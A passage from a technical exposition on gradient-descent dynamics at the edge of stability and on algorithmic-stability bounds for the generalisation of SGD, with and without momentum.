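In the original two-example problem this gives 0.015 at η = 0.1, as before, and 0.43 at η = 0.5. In flat directions nothing pulls the parameters back, so if the individual gradients have any component there, SGD follows a random walk whose mean squared distance grows without limit. This drift does not change the quadratic loss, but it may change the network's predictions on new data.

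Classification with cross-entropy has no perfect fit at any finite parameter value, so there is no minimum around which to linearise. For two-layer networks trained with this loss, Emmanouilidis and colleagues instead define a stable set of parameters and prove a bound on the probability that the next SGD step leaves it. The bound falls exponentially as the batch size grows or the loss shrinks. They also prove that if SGD does leave, it returns within a bounded number of steps with high probability, for any learning rate.

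## Checking the theory against neural networks trained at large learning rates

With exact gradients, the descent lemma's guarantee that a step lowers the loss holds only if η is below 2 divided by the sharpness. Neural networks trained at ordinary learning rates do not stay well below this limit. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, building on earlier observations, tracked the sharpness of networks during full-batch gradient descent. At a fixed learning rate, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered there for a long part of the run. The loss rose at many steps but kept falling over longer stretches. When they lowered η partway through a run, the sharpness resumed its rise towards the new, higher limit.

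A quadratic approximation predicts divergence when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so it cannot explain why these runs do not diverge. The loss is also no longer a Lyapunov function, because it does not fall at every step. Analysing this phase requires the cubic term in the expansion of the loss and a different Lyapunov function.

### How gradient descent brings the sharpness back

In 2023 Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee traced the recovery to the cubic term of the loss and named the mechanism self-stabilisation. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives a loss in two parameters that shows it. In slightly different notation it is

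f(x, s) = ½(s + ζx)x² − ε(x + s),

where ε is small and ζ is a constant. The first term is a valley whose floor is the line x = 0. On the floor the curvature across the valley is s, so s is the sharpness. The second term makes the floor slope gently towards larger s. One step of gradient descent gives

x₊ = x − η(sx + (3/2)ζx² − ε), s₊ = s + ηε − (η/2)x².

The run then goes through a loop:

1. While x is close to 0, s rises by about ηε per step. Cohen and colleagues call this progressive sharpening.
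2. Once s exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηs is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When x² exceeds 2ε, the term −(η/2)x² outweighs ηε, and s falls.
4. Once s is below 2/η, x shrinks again. When x² drops below 2ε, s starts to rise.

The term ½sx² is cubic in the two parameters. A quadratic approximation would hold s constant, so s could not fall and the oscillation would grow forever. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 6.67. The sharpness rises by 0.003 per step on the valley floor and starts to fall when |x| exceeds 0.14.

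Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, describes the same effect for a general loss. Suppose the iterates alternate between c + ru and c − ru, where c is the centre of the oscillation, u is a unit vector along the sharpest direction and r is the size of the oscillation. Over two steps the large opposite moves nearly cancel, and the centre moves against the average of the gradients at the two ends. A Taylor expansion of that average gives

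∇f(c) + (r²/2)∇(uᵀ∇²f(c)u),

with u held fixed in the second gradient. The extra term pushes the centre towards lower curvature along u, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation.

### The energy of the oscillation

Near the threshold, write x = (−1)ᵏ√ε·a and s = 2/η + √ε·y. Then a is the rescaled size of the oscillation and y is the rescaled distance of the sharpness from 2/η. In the time variable τ = √ε·k, Berthier obtains the equations that Damian and colleagues had found,

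da/dτ = ηay, dy/dτ = η(1 − a²/2).

They conserve the energy

E = y²/2 + a²/4 − ½ log a².

Differentiating E confirms this, because the first term contributes ηy(1 − a²/2) and the other two contribute (a/2 − 1/a)ηay = ηy(a²/2 − 1), which cancels it. The energy is lowest at a² = 2 and y = 0, where the oscillation has constant size and the sharpness equals 2/η. From any other start, the pair (a, y) circulates around this point in a closed loop. The system behaves like a weight on a frictionless spring, so E can be used to prove that the loops stay bounded but not that they die out. A small loop takes about 2π/(η√(2ε)) steps, which is 148 in the example and about 1,480 if ε is 0.0001.

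On the slower time scale T = εk, Berthier finds that the energy drifts:

dE/dT = η²(2 − 9ζ²)⟨y²⟩,

where ⟨y²⟩ is the average of y² over one loop. The derivation shows where the two numbers come from. The finite size of the steps adds energy, which gives the 2. The term ½ζx³ makes one wall of the valley steeper than the other and removes energy, which gives the −9ζ². If ζ² exceeds 2/9, E falls and becomes a Lyapunov function for the loops, so the fluctuations die out and the sharpness settles at 2/η. With ζ = 1, η = 0.3 and ε = 0.0001, a small loop loses about 9% of its excess energy per circuit. If ζ² is below 2/9, E grows until the expansion behind the formula breaks down, and in simulations it then saturates at a large value.

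Berthier derives the drift only for this two-variable example. Neural networks always appear to lose energy while a single Hessian eigenvalue is at 2/η, and nobody has explained which property of their loss functions causes this.

The fluctuations persist once a second eigenvalue reaches 2/η. Keeping several eigenvalues at 2/η requires an oscillation with a particular covariance matrix, which in general has rank above one. At any moment the iterates oscillate along a single vector, whose covariance has rank one, so the vector has to keep changing for the time-averaged covariance to match the required one. Berthier illustrates this with a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained at η = 0.03 on part of the CIFAR-10 image set. The fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at 2/η, and stayed larger after the second reached it.

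### Central flow and the loss at the centre

Averaging over both the oscillation and the slower loops leaves only the motion of the centre. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues modelled this motion in 2025 with the central flow, and it tracked the averaged path of gradient descent closely on a wide range of networks. If S(c) is the sharpness at the centre and one eigenvalue is at the edge, the flow is

dc/dt = −∇f(c) − (σ²/2)∇S(c).

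Here σ² is the mean squared size of the oscillation. It is zero while the sharpness S is below 2/η. At the threshold it takes the value that stops S from rising, which is −2∇fᵀ∇S/‖∇S‖² as long as this is positive. The flow therefore follows the negative gradient, constrained to the region where S is at most 2/η.

This restores a Lyapunov function. While σ² is positive, the centre moves at right angles to ∇S. Multiplying the equation by dc/dt then gives

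df(c)/dt = −‖dc/dt‖² ≤ 0.

The loss at the centre never rises along the central flow, although the loss at the iterates does. The iterates sit on the walls of the valley, so their average loss is higher than the loss at the centre by about σ²/η.

The inequality gives no rate of convergence, and the flow can stop where the gradient is not zero. In the two-variable example it stops at s = 2/η, because lowering the loss further would require increasing the sharpness. With more directions along the valley floor, the centre can usually keep moving along the boundary of the allowed region.

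The original derivation of the central flow was heuristic. To find a limit in which the flow becomes exact, Berthier writes the loss as g + εh, where g has a valley of minimisers and εh is a weak slope along it, and lets ε go to zero at fixed η. Shrinking η instead does not work, because the sharpness then never reaches 2/η. As ε goes to zero, the dynamics separate into three time scales. The iterates change sign across the valley at every step, self-stabilisation takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and motion along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001 these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow is the leading term of the expansion, and the loops appear at the next order.

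Berthier uses the method of multiple scales, which matches terms of equal order in ε but does not bound the terms it leaves out. Berthier therefore presents the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path never enters the region above 2/η, and this can fail. Without the term −εx in the example, x becomes exponentially small during the approach to the edge, and s can climb far past 2/η before the oscillation is large enough to correct it. In a simulation with ε = 0.03, the delayed correction was so large that the run diverged.

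### Rod flow and edge flow

Two other models keep the self-stabilisation loops and average out only the step-to-step oscillation. Rod flow treats successive iterates as the ends of a rod and has separate equations for the rod's midpoint and extent. Marion's edge flow has equations for the oscillation's centre, direction u and size r. The size follows dr/dt = (S − 2/η)r, so the oscillation grows when S is above 2/η and shrinks when S is below it.

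| Model | What it tracks | Self-stabilisation loops | Main work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Centre; the oscillation follows from it | Averaged out | Top eigenvectors of the Hessian and a constrained matrix problem |
| Rod flow | Midpoint and extent | Kept | Updating and orthogonalising a low-rank matrix |
| Edge flow | Centre, direction and size | Kept | Two gradients and one Hessian–vector product |

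At its coarsest setting, edge flow takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent. Marion objected that the original rod flow misses self-stabilisation at the onset of the edge. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, then corrected the error and derived rod flow and central flow from one function of two points,

f(w) + f(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η),

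which Elon Litman had introduced. Its gradient vanishes exactly when gradient descent maps w to w′ and w′ back to w. Regis and Chewi show that central flow is rod flow averaged over the loops, and they extend both flows to heavy ball and Adam. In Berthier's comparison on the two-variable example, the finer models produce loops, but often with the wrong size or timing, so their gain in accuracy over the central flow is small.

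### Cross-entropy loss with mini-batches

All of these flows describe gradient descent with exact gradients. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that mini-batch training of a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss converges at any learning rate. With K classes and inputs of length at most 1, the sharpness is at most twice the loss f. Both the curvature and the gradient noise vanish as the loss falls, so stability does not depend on a cubic term.

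Their data are separable, meaning that some classifier W* of unit length gives each example's correct class a score at least γ > 0 above every other class. Let G be the average probability that the present classifier W assigns to wrong classes. The proof uses two inequalities:

- Moving towards W* lowers the loss at a rate of at least γG, so −∇f(W)ᵀW* ≥ γG.
- For batch size B, the mean squared mini-batch gradient is at most 2(1 + 1/B)G.

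The Lyapunov function is the squared distance V = ‖W − U‖² to a target U = U₁ + U₂, where U₁ is a multiple of W* and U₂ = (η/γ)(1 + 1/B)W*. The purpose of U₂ is to push the target further out. By the first inequality, it contributes at most −2η²(1 + 1/B)G to the drift. This cancels the usual term of order η², which the second inequality bounds by the same amount. Convexity handles what remains:

E[V₊] − V ≤ 2η(f(U₁) − f(W)).

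On average, then, the classifier approaches U whenever its loss is above that of U₁, however large η is. Choosing the length of U₁ as ln(γ²ηt)/γ and summing over t steps from W = 0 bounds the smallest expected loss by

(K − 1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/B)²)/(γ²ηt).

A large learning rate affects the bound through the η² term in the distance to the target. With K = 10, γ = 0.1, B = 32 and a million steps, the bound is 0.0095 for η = 1, 0.0025 for η = 10 and 0.011 for η = 100.

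A bound on the last iterate needs the loss itself as a Lyapunov function. For n examples and γ ≤ 1, the stable set contains the classifiers whose loss is at most

min{1/(16η(1 + 2n/(Bγ²))), 1/(√2·nη), 1/n}.

Inside this region, the expected loss falls by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖² per step. As long as the run stays there, the expected loss at the final step falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors.

The probability that the next step leaves the set is at most 2exp(−BD/(4ηf^(3/2))), where D approaches a positive constant as the loss f goes to zero. The run can leave only if the error in the mini-batch gradient exceeds a certain size, and a concentration inequality bounds the probability of that. Well inside the set, halving the loss makes the exponent about 2.8 times as large. After an exit, the run returns with probability at least 1 − δ within a number of steps of order

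(K + η²(1 + 1/B)²)/(γ²ηδf̃),

up to logarithms, where f̃ is the loss at the boundary of the set.

The constants are very pessimistic. For n = 1,000, K = 10, γ = 0.1, B = 32 and η = 10, the stable set requires a loss below about 0.000001, although the sharpness is at most 2/η once the loss is below 0.1. The theorem guarantees entry into this set with 90% probability only within about 55 billion steps. At a loss of 90% of the threshold, the bound on the probability of leaving is below 10⁻⁵⁰, so in this example practitioners would not see the repeated exits and returns that the theory allows.

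The extension to two-layer networks fixes the output weights and requires the slope of the activation function to stay between α and 1, with α above 1/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.1, the slope must be at least 0.91, so the network is close to linear. Emmanouilidis and colleagues also ran SGD on an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, which the theorem does not cover. The loss fell unevenly, at a rate of roughly 1/t, and fell faster with larger learning rates.

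### Batch sharpness

For SGD on squared error, the sharpness of the full loss often settles well below 2/η. In 2024 Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed a different measure, batch sharpness. For a mini-batch with gradient g and Hessian H, it is the curvature of that mini-batch's own loss along its own gradient, averaged over mini-batches:

E[gᵀHg/‖g‖²].

A step of length η on the mini-batch's quadratic approximation changes its loss by −η‖g‖² + (η²/2)gᵀHg. When the ratio gᵀHg/‖g‖² equals 2/η, the step passes the minimum along its direction and ends at the same loss. In experiments with plain SGD, batch sharpness rose and then stayed close to 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano proved that SGD diverges on the quadratic approximation if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by any fixed proportion.

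The converse does not hold. In the two-example problem with a perfect fit and curvatures 1 and 4, batch sharpness is 2.5 everywhere, so it indicates instability only for η above 0.8, but mean-square stability already fails at η = 0.59.

### Two plateaus with momentum

Momentum changes the plateau in a way that depends on the batch size. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η with small batches. With large batches it settles near 2(1 + β)/η for heavy ball and 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for Nesterov's method. For β = 0.9 and η = 0.01 the values are:

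| Method | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 200 | 200 |
| Heavy ball | 20 | 380 |
| Nesterov | 20 | 136 |

With small batches, momentum keeps training in regions ten times flatter than plain SGD does at the same η. The sharpness of 20 equals 2/α for the effective learning rate α = 0.1, consistent with the mean-square limit for heavy ball when the variance of the curvature dominates. In a test with batch size 4, heavy ball at η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 reached about the same sharpness as plain SGD at η = 0.01, which has the same α, but the parameters of the two runs did not track each other.

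Most of these experiments trained small fully connected or convolutional networks with squared error on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. A small batch here has at most 16 images. The transition between the two plateaus is wide and includes many of the batch sizes that practitioners use on CIFAR-10. Nesterov's method reached its large-batch level at a batch size almost ten times smaller than heavy ball did.

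A plateau alone does not prove that instability sets the level, so the researchers also changed the settings in the middle of a run. At step 75,000 of a run with batch size 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, the small-batch formula gives a plateau of 50. Raising β to 0.95 lowers the predicted plateau to 25, and raising η to 0.0067 lowers it to 30. Each change made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled near the new level. Cutting the batch size had the same effect. This test is the most informative because, when the batch size changes, only the batch sharpness rises and the sharpness of the full loss stays the same.

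The tests cover only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number images, with networks no larger than a ResNet-18. No theorem shows that a batch sharpness above either plateau makes SGD with momentum diverge. With large batches, the batch sharpness sometimes settled slightly below the predicted value.

### Language models trained with AdamW

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested whether language models trained with AdamW also reach the edge of stability. They trained models of 43 million to 787 million parameters, mostly on web text, and examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. At each checkpoint they froze Adam's per-parameter step sizes and replaced each mini-batch loss with its quadratic approximation.

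These quadratic models diverged at every learning rate because the Hessian of the average loss had negative eigenvalues. A quadratic with negative curvature has no minimum, so a smaller learning rate only slows the divergence. The real runs remained stable. After the warm-up phase, the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth the magnitude of the most positive one. Cai and colleagues call this state the edge of convexity and observed it throughout their experiments.

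To test the learning rate separately, they added a quadratic penalty just strong enough to cancel the negative curvature. They then simulated a fixed number of steps at several learning rates, using the same mini-batches each time, and recorded the critical rate, the smallest at which the parameters moved beyond a set distance. In one illustration the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. The critical rate was similarly close to the actual one at many checkpoints. This estimate depends on the length of the simulation and the chosen distance. The penalty could also shift it by raising the positive curvatures. With exact gradients, a penalty of a tenth of the largest curvature would lower the critical rate by about 9%.

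The edge of stability was common but not universal:

- **Batch size.** In the smallest model, the edge covered more of the run at batch sizes 512 and 1,024 than at 256. Below a threshold batch size, the simulations after the early phase stayed bounded at every learning rate tried. Across five datasets, this threshold rose with the largest batch size that still gave nearly the best final loss. That is a correlation over five points.
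- **Learning-rate decay.** When the learning rate fell, the run often left the edge. It could return as the critical rate drifted down, but after a large enough cut it never did.
- **Very high learning rates.** At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only about a tenth of the actual one. These runs continued, but they ended with a higher loss.

According to *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Kalra and colleagues (2026) reported rising sharpness and similar edge-of-stability behaviour when training models of up to 7 billion parameters with AdamW.

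### Muon

Chen and colleagues studied Muon, an optimiser that keeps the singular directions of each weight matrix's gradient but sets all its non-zero singular values to about 1. They removed its momentum to isolate this step, and trained small networks and language models of 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters.

For gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, three things happen together at ηλ = 2. The loss stops changing, each step exactly reverses the last one, and the curvature reaches the stability limit. With Muon they separate. The expected change in the loss over one step is

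(η²‖∇f‖∗/2)(s_M − 2ρ/η),

where ‖∇f‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of the gradient. The number ρ is the share of the possible first-order decrease that the mini-batch directions achieve, and s_M is an effective curvature along the step. Since Chen and colleagues define s_M as whatever makes this identity exact, reaching the boundary 2ρ/η means only that the expected loss has stopped falling.

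The authors still prove a consequence of the identity, using the loss as a Lyapunov function. If s_M stayed a fixed distance below 2ρ/η, the loss would fall on average at every step by an amount proportional to ‖∇f‖∗. A loss that is bounded below cannot do this when these amounts have an infinite sum, so s_M must keep returning to the boundary or cross it. The argument assumes a constant learning rate and does not explain why the curvature rises.

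In the 130-million-parameter runs, at batch size 32 and peak learning rates from 0.02 to 0.12, s_M reached its boundary early. The largest curvature over all steps of the permitted size approached 2/η only later.

The cosine between successive steps, which would be −1 for an exact reversal, stayed much closer to 0 than to −1 in both the 130-million and 1-billion models. Larger batches moved it towards −1 in the small networks. A matrix least-squares example with three input directions of equal curvature 1 and η = 1 shows why curvature does not determine this cosine. If the gradient's singular values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the next step points the same way and the cosine is 1. If they are 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, two of the three directions flip and the cosine is −1/3. The effective curvature is 2/3 in both cases.

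Chen and colleagues also raised the learning rate at saved checkpoints of the 22-million and 130-million models. The loss could rise at first, but the validation loss was lower at the end of the planned schedule. Practitioners run Muon with momentum, but these experiments were run without it.

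## Bounding the generalisation gap by comparing two training runs

The convergence proofs so far use the smoothness and curvature of the training loss and the noise of its mini-batch gradients, but not the distribution that the examples came from. A model could store the right output for every training input and return zero for any other input. Its training loss would be zero, and an algorithm might converge to this model exponentially fast, but its predictions on new inputs would be useless.

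We therefore need another argument to bound the generalisation gap, and we use algorithmic stability. A model that hardly changes when we replace a training example cannot have memorised that example. We measure this change by running SGD on two datasets that differ in one example, and we use the distance between the two runs' parameters as a Lyapunov function.

### Why a stable algorithm generalises

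Let ℓ(x; z) be the loss of parameters x on example z, and let A(S) be the parameters that an algorithm produces from a dataset S of n examples. Following Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff, who introduced the idea in 2002, the algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

for every test example z and every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example. The average is over the algorithm's random choices.

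Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, prove that the expected generalisation gap of an ε-uniformly stable algorithm is at most ε. The proof pairs each training example zᵢ with a fresh example zᵢ′ from the same distribution. Swapping the two changes no expectation, so the expected loss on zᵢ of a model trained with zᵢ equals the expected loss on zᵢ′ of a model trained with zᵢ′ in its place. The gap is therefore an average of expected differences between two models' losses on the same example zᵢ′, where the models' training sets differ in one example. By uniform stability, each expected difference is at most ε. The bound holds on average over datasets, so an unlucky dataset can have a larger gap.

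### The distance between the runs

Suppose two runs of SGD, one on S and the other on S′, start from the same point and draw the same example indices at every step. Let δ = ‖x − x′‖ be the distance between their iterates. Assume that each example's loss is convex and L-smooth, with gradients of norm at most G.

With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw an example that the two datasets share. Let g and g′ be its gradients at x and x′. Then

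δ₊² = δ² − 2η(g − g′)ᵀ(x − x′) + η²‖g − g′‖² ≤ δ² − η(2/L − η)‖g − g′‖²,

because convexity and smoothness give (g − g′)ᵀ(x − x′) ≥ ‖g − g′‖²/L. For η ≤ 2/L the distance does not grow. With probability 1/n, SGD draws the example that differs. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, and the distance grows by at most 2ηG. Averaging the two cases gives the drift

E[δ₊] ≤ E[δ] + 2ηG/n.

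Since δ starts at zero, its mean after T steps is at most 2ηGT/n. The losses of the two models on any example differ by at most Gδ, so

generalisation gap ≤ 2ηG²T/n.

For η = 0.01, G = 1, T = 10⁴ and n = 10⁵, the bound is 0.002. In about 90% of such runs, SGD never draws the differing example and the two runs are identical. After 100 passes through the data, or 10⁷ steps, the bound is 2, which is useless if the loss is around 1. Larger mini-batches leave the bound unchanged, because a batch of B examples is B times as likely to contain the differing example but gives it only 1/B of the weight.

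The gap can grow linearly with T, as the bound does. Suppose ℓ(x; z) = −zx, where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and SGD starts at x = 0. Each step adds η times the z it draws, so after T steps x averages ηTz̄, where z̄ is the mean of the training examples. The expected training loss is −ηT·E[z̄²] = −ηT/n. The expected loss on new data is zero, so the gap is ηT/n, half the bound. For exact gradients, *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) proves the same bound on uniform stability and shows that a linear loss attains it.

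Two runs can also separate on a shared example when the loss is not smooth. On the loss |x|, for instance, a step of η = 0.1 takes 0.001 to −0.099 and −0.001 to 0.099. Shin and Park (2026) list the known results for such losses in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*. The distance between two SGD runs can be of order ηT^(3/2)/n.

They also show that if gradient descent rounds each step to a grid, replacing one example can move every rounded step to the next grid value, and the runs then separate at a constant speed however large n is. On data with two possible examples, the generalisation gap is still at most 2ηG²T/√n, so a small gap is possible without algorithmic stability.

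### How long to train

The gap bound grows with ηT while the bound on the training loss falls, so there is a best compromise. For the average of the iterates, Hardt and colleagues halve the gap bound. Let D be the distance from the start to a minimiser of the training loss. The expected loss on new data then exceeds the expected minimum of the training loss by at most

D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + ηG²T/n.

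With the best constant learning rate η, the bound becomes (DG/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T). For D = G = 1 and n = 10⁵, it is 0.0055 after one pass and approaches 0.0045 as the number of passes grows. The bound stays small under long training only because the best η falls roughly like 1/T.

### Strong convexity removes the dependence on T

If each example's loss is μ-strongly convex and η ≤ 1/L, a step on a shared example shrinks the distance by a factor of at most 1 − ημ. The drift becomes

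E[δ₊] ≤ (1 − ημ)E[δ] + 2ηG/n,

which has the same form as the recursion behind the noise floor. The mean distance never exceeds 2G/(μn), and the gap is at most 2G²/(μn) for any T. Gradients of a strongly convex loss are unbounded on the whole space, so Hardt and colleagues project the parameters onto a bounded convex set after each step. Projection does not increase the distance.

For μ = 0.01, G = 1 and n = 10⁵, the bound is 0.002. At η = 0.01, the convex bound reaches this value after 10⁴ steps and keeps growing.

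In the two-example problem, the distance between the two runs levels off. Changing the first output from 1 to 3 changes the first slope from x − 1 to x − 3. At η = 0.1, the difference d between the runs becomes 0.9d + 0.2 when SGD draws the first example and 0.6d when it draws the second. The mean difference approaches 0.4, which is the distance between the two minimisers, 1.8 and 2.2.

### What goes wrong without convexity

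Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by as much as 1 + ηL. The same recursion then gives a bound proportional to (1 + ηL)ᵀ. With η = 0.01, L = 1 and T = 10⁴, this factor is about 10⁴³, too large for any realistic dataset size to offset.

Hardt and colleagues obtain a useful bound by letting the learning rate fall at least as fast as c/t and using the time before SGD first draws the differing example. The probability that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. Otherwise the runs are still identical at step t₀, and from then on the smaller learning rates limit the growth to a factor of about (T/t₀)^(cL). For losses between 0 and 1, choosing the best t₀ gives

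gap ≤ ((1 + 1/(cL))/(n − 1))·(2cG²)^(1/(cL+1))·T^(cL/(cL+1)).

With c = L = G = 1 and n = 10⁵, the bound is 0.003 after 10⁴ steps and 0.09 after 100 passes. But the learning rates over those 100 passes add up to only about 17, less than the total for 2,000 steps at η = 0.01. With L = 100 instead, the bound is 0.91 after a single pass, close to the loss's maximum of 1.

The argument does not work for gradient descent, which uses the differing example from the first step. If the run starts on a ridge between two minima, a tiny change in the data can determine which one it moves towards.

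Hardt and colleagues trained image classifiers and a recurrent language model twice each, using the same random seed but datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two runs' parameters grew more slowly than linearly, whereas the theoretical bound grew exponentially. This distance rose and fell with the generalisation gap, and halving the learning rate roughly halved the gap. When the differing example came at the very start of training, the distance grew much faster, most clearly on ImageNet.

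### Bounds that hold at every step

Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, look for bounds that do not grow with T even when the learning rate is constant. They compare the probability distributions of the two runs' parameters. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance between paired draws from the two distributions under the best possible pairing. The method has three steps:

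1. **Ergodicity.** Show that SGD on S forgets its starting point. After k steps from x and from y, the two distributions must be at most Cρᵏ‖x − y‖ apart, with ρ < 1.
2. **A Lyapunov function.** Find V ≥ 1 such that a step on S′ satisfies E[V(x₊)] ≤ qV(x) + b with q < 1, a Foster–Lyapunov drift condition. The mean of V then never exceeds M = max{V(x₀), b/(1 − q)}.
3. **Comparison of transition kernels.** A transition kernel gives the distribution of the next state from each state. Find γ such that one step on S and one step on S′, both from x, give distributions at most γV(x) apart.

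Replacing the example adds at most γM to the distance at each step, and ergodicity shrinks the contributions of earlier steps. Summing the geometric series bounds the distance by CγM(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ) at every step k. In least squares, V = 1 + ‖x‖ can serve as the Lyapunov function, and γ is at most 2ηR²/n for data of length at most R. The contraction rate is ρ = E‖I − ηH‖, where H is the Hessian of a mini-batch. This rate is below 1 only if some mini-batches have curvature in every direction, which requires at least as many examples per batch as parameters.

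| Loss of each example | Noise added to SGD | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | None | Order 1/n at every step |
| Dissipative | Yes | Order B/n at every step, for batch size B |
| Dissipative | None | Constant in time, but does not vanish as n grows |
| Convex, between merely and strongly convex | None | Order n^(−1/p) with 1 < p < 2, for the stationary distributions only |

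A dissipative loss satisfies

(∇f(x) − ∇f(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≥ m‖x − y‖² − K.

Yu and colleagues used a similar condition for losses that are convex-like only far from the origin. The added noise must have mean zero, finite variance and a positive density everywhere, which lets runs from different starting points merge. It need not be Gaussian. All four results also assume bounded data and a small enough learning rate.

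The second row is the most interesting for neural networks, but its constant can be very large. For Gaussian noise, the explicit lower bound on the probability of merging is exponentially small in 1/η². In the third row, the distance bound contains the permanent term √(2K/m). The loss x² + 10 sin x satisfies the condition with m = 1 and K = 100, so this term is about 14, almost three times the distance between the loss's two minima.

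The Wasserstein distance also only controls differences in functions with bounded slope. A strongly convex loss has unbounded slope, so the resulting generalisation bounds apply to a surrogate, such as the loss capped at some value.

### The dispute over momentum

In discussing open problems, Hardt and colleagues suggested that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation, since momentum methods are less robust to noise. Later authors treated this as a conjecture, and their results seem to contradict one another.

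**The linear counterexample.** Ramezani-Kebrya, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum*, study heavy ball on a linear loss in one variable. In one dataset every example has slope G, and in the other a single example has slope −G. The losses of the two runs then differ on average by

(2ηG²/n)·Σ (T − j)βʲ,

where j runs from 0 to T − 1. For long runs this is close to 2αG²T/n, where α = η/(1 − β) is the effective learning rate. With the earlier numbers and β = 0.9, it is 0.020 instead of 0.002.

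Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues describe the difference as unbounded over many passes. This requires T to grow faster than n, and they point out that the difference is then unbounded without momentum too. Their example also confines the parameter to [−1, 1] and assumes that the runs stay inside, which limits the total movement to 2 and the difference to 4G/n. The difference can therefore grow without bound only if the interval is removed. They also note that a lack of uniform stability does not prove poor generalisation.

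Their remedy is to use momentum only early in training. When they trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, the gap was smallest when they switched momentum off after 50 epochs, but the validation loss hardly changed. For strongly convex losses, they prove a bound of order 1/n with momentum throughout, provided β < ηLμ/(3(L + μ)). At κ = 100 and η = 1/L, this requires β < 0.0033.

Chen, Jin and Yu showed that the instability of Nesterov's method on convex quadratics grows at most like T²/n, and conjectured the same for all convex losses. In *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, Attia and Koren (2021) disproved the conjecture by constructing a smooth convex loss with bounded gradients on which the instability grows exponentially with the number of steps.

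A small calculation shows how such growth can arise. Take η = 1/L and β close to 1, and let h be the average curvature between the points where the two runs compute their gradients. Apart from the direct effect of the replaced example, the difference between the runs obeys

dₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)(dₖ + β(dₖ − dₖ₋₁)).

Suppose h cycles through the values 0, L, 0. If the last two differences were 0 and 1, the next three are about 2, 0 and −2, so the pattern repeats at twice the size and with the opposite sign. At this rate, an initial difference proportional to 1/n grows by a factor of n = 10⁵ in about 50 steps. This cannot happen on a quadratic, where h is constant.

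**The 2026 theorem.** Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, bound the mean squared distance between the runs, averaged over random datasets and over which example changes. Each example's loss must be non-negative, convex and L-smooth, but its gradients may be unbounded. For heavy ball with constant β and η ≤ (1 − β)²/(L(1 + β)(3 − β)), they prove

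E‖x − x′‖² ≤ (2(1 + β)²/(1 − β)³ + T/((1 − β)²n))·(8eLη²/n)·Σ E[f(xₖ)],

where e is Euler's number and the sum runs over the T steps.

Expanding the squared distance between the two runs gives the inner product of their differences in position and momentum. Momentum is a weighted sum of past gradients, so this product splits into one term for each past step. For steps where the runs drew a shared example, convexity and smoothness make the term large enough to offset the squared gradient differences, provided η is small enough. The remaining terms come from steps that drew the differing example. The gradients at those steps satisfy ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2Lℓ, so a low training loss improves the bound.

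Compared with SGD at the same η, momentum worsens the distance bound by at most a factor of order (1 − β)^(−3/2), or about 32 at β = 0.9, ignoring constants. At the same effective learning rate, the factor is smaller and shrinks during training, falling at β = 0.9 from 6 early on to 1.3 after 100 passes through the data.

Lei and colleagues combine this with a bound on the training loss. Let f̄ be the lowest achievable expected loss on new data. If T is at least of order n/(1 − β) and η is proportional to (1 − β)n/(T√(nf̄)), the expected loss of the average iterate exceeds f̄ by order √(f̄/n). This is the best possible dependence on n in general. If f̄ is below 1/n, a different learning rate reduces the excess to order 1/n. The same rates hold for Nesterov's method with constant β. The factor 1 − β in the learning rate keeps α the same for every β, so the theorem shows that momentum need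 not harm generalisation, but not that it helps.

| Result | Method | Losses | Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Jin and Yu | Nesterov, exact gradients | Convex quadratic | Worst case over datasets | At most T²/n |
| Attia and Koren | Nesterov, β rising to 1, exact gradients | One constructed convex loss | Worst case | Exponential in T |
| Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues | Heavy ball, constant β, random examples | Linear | One pair of datasets | About 2αG²T/n |
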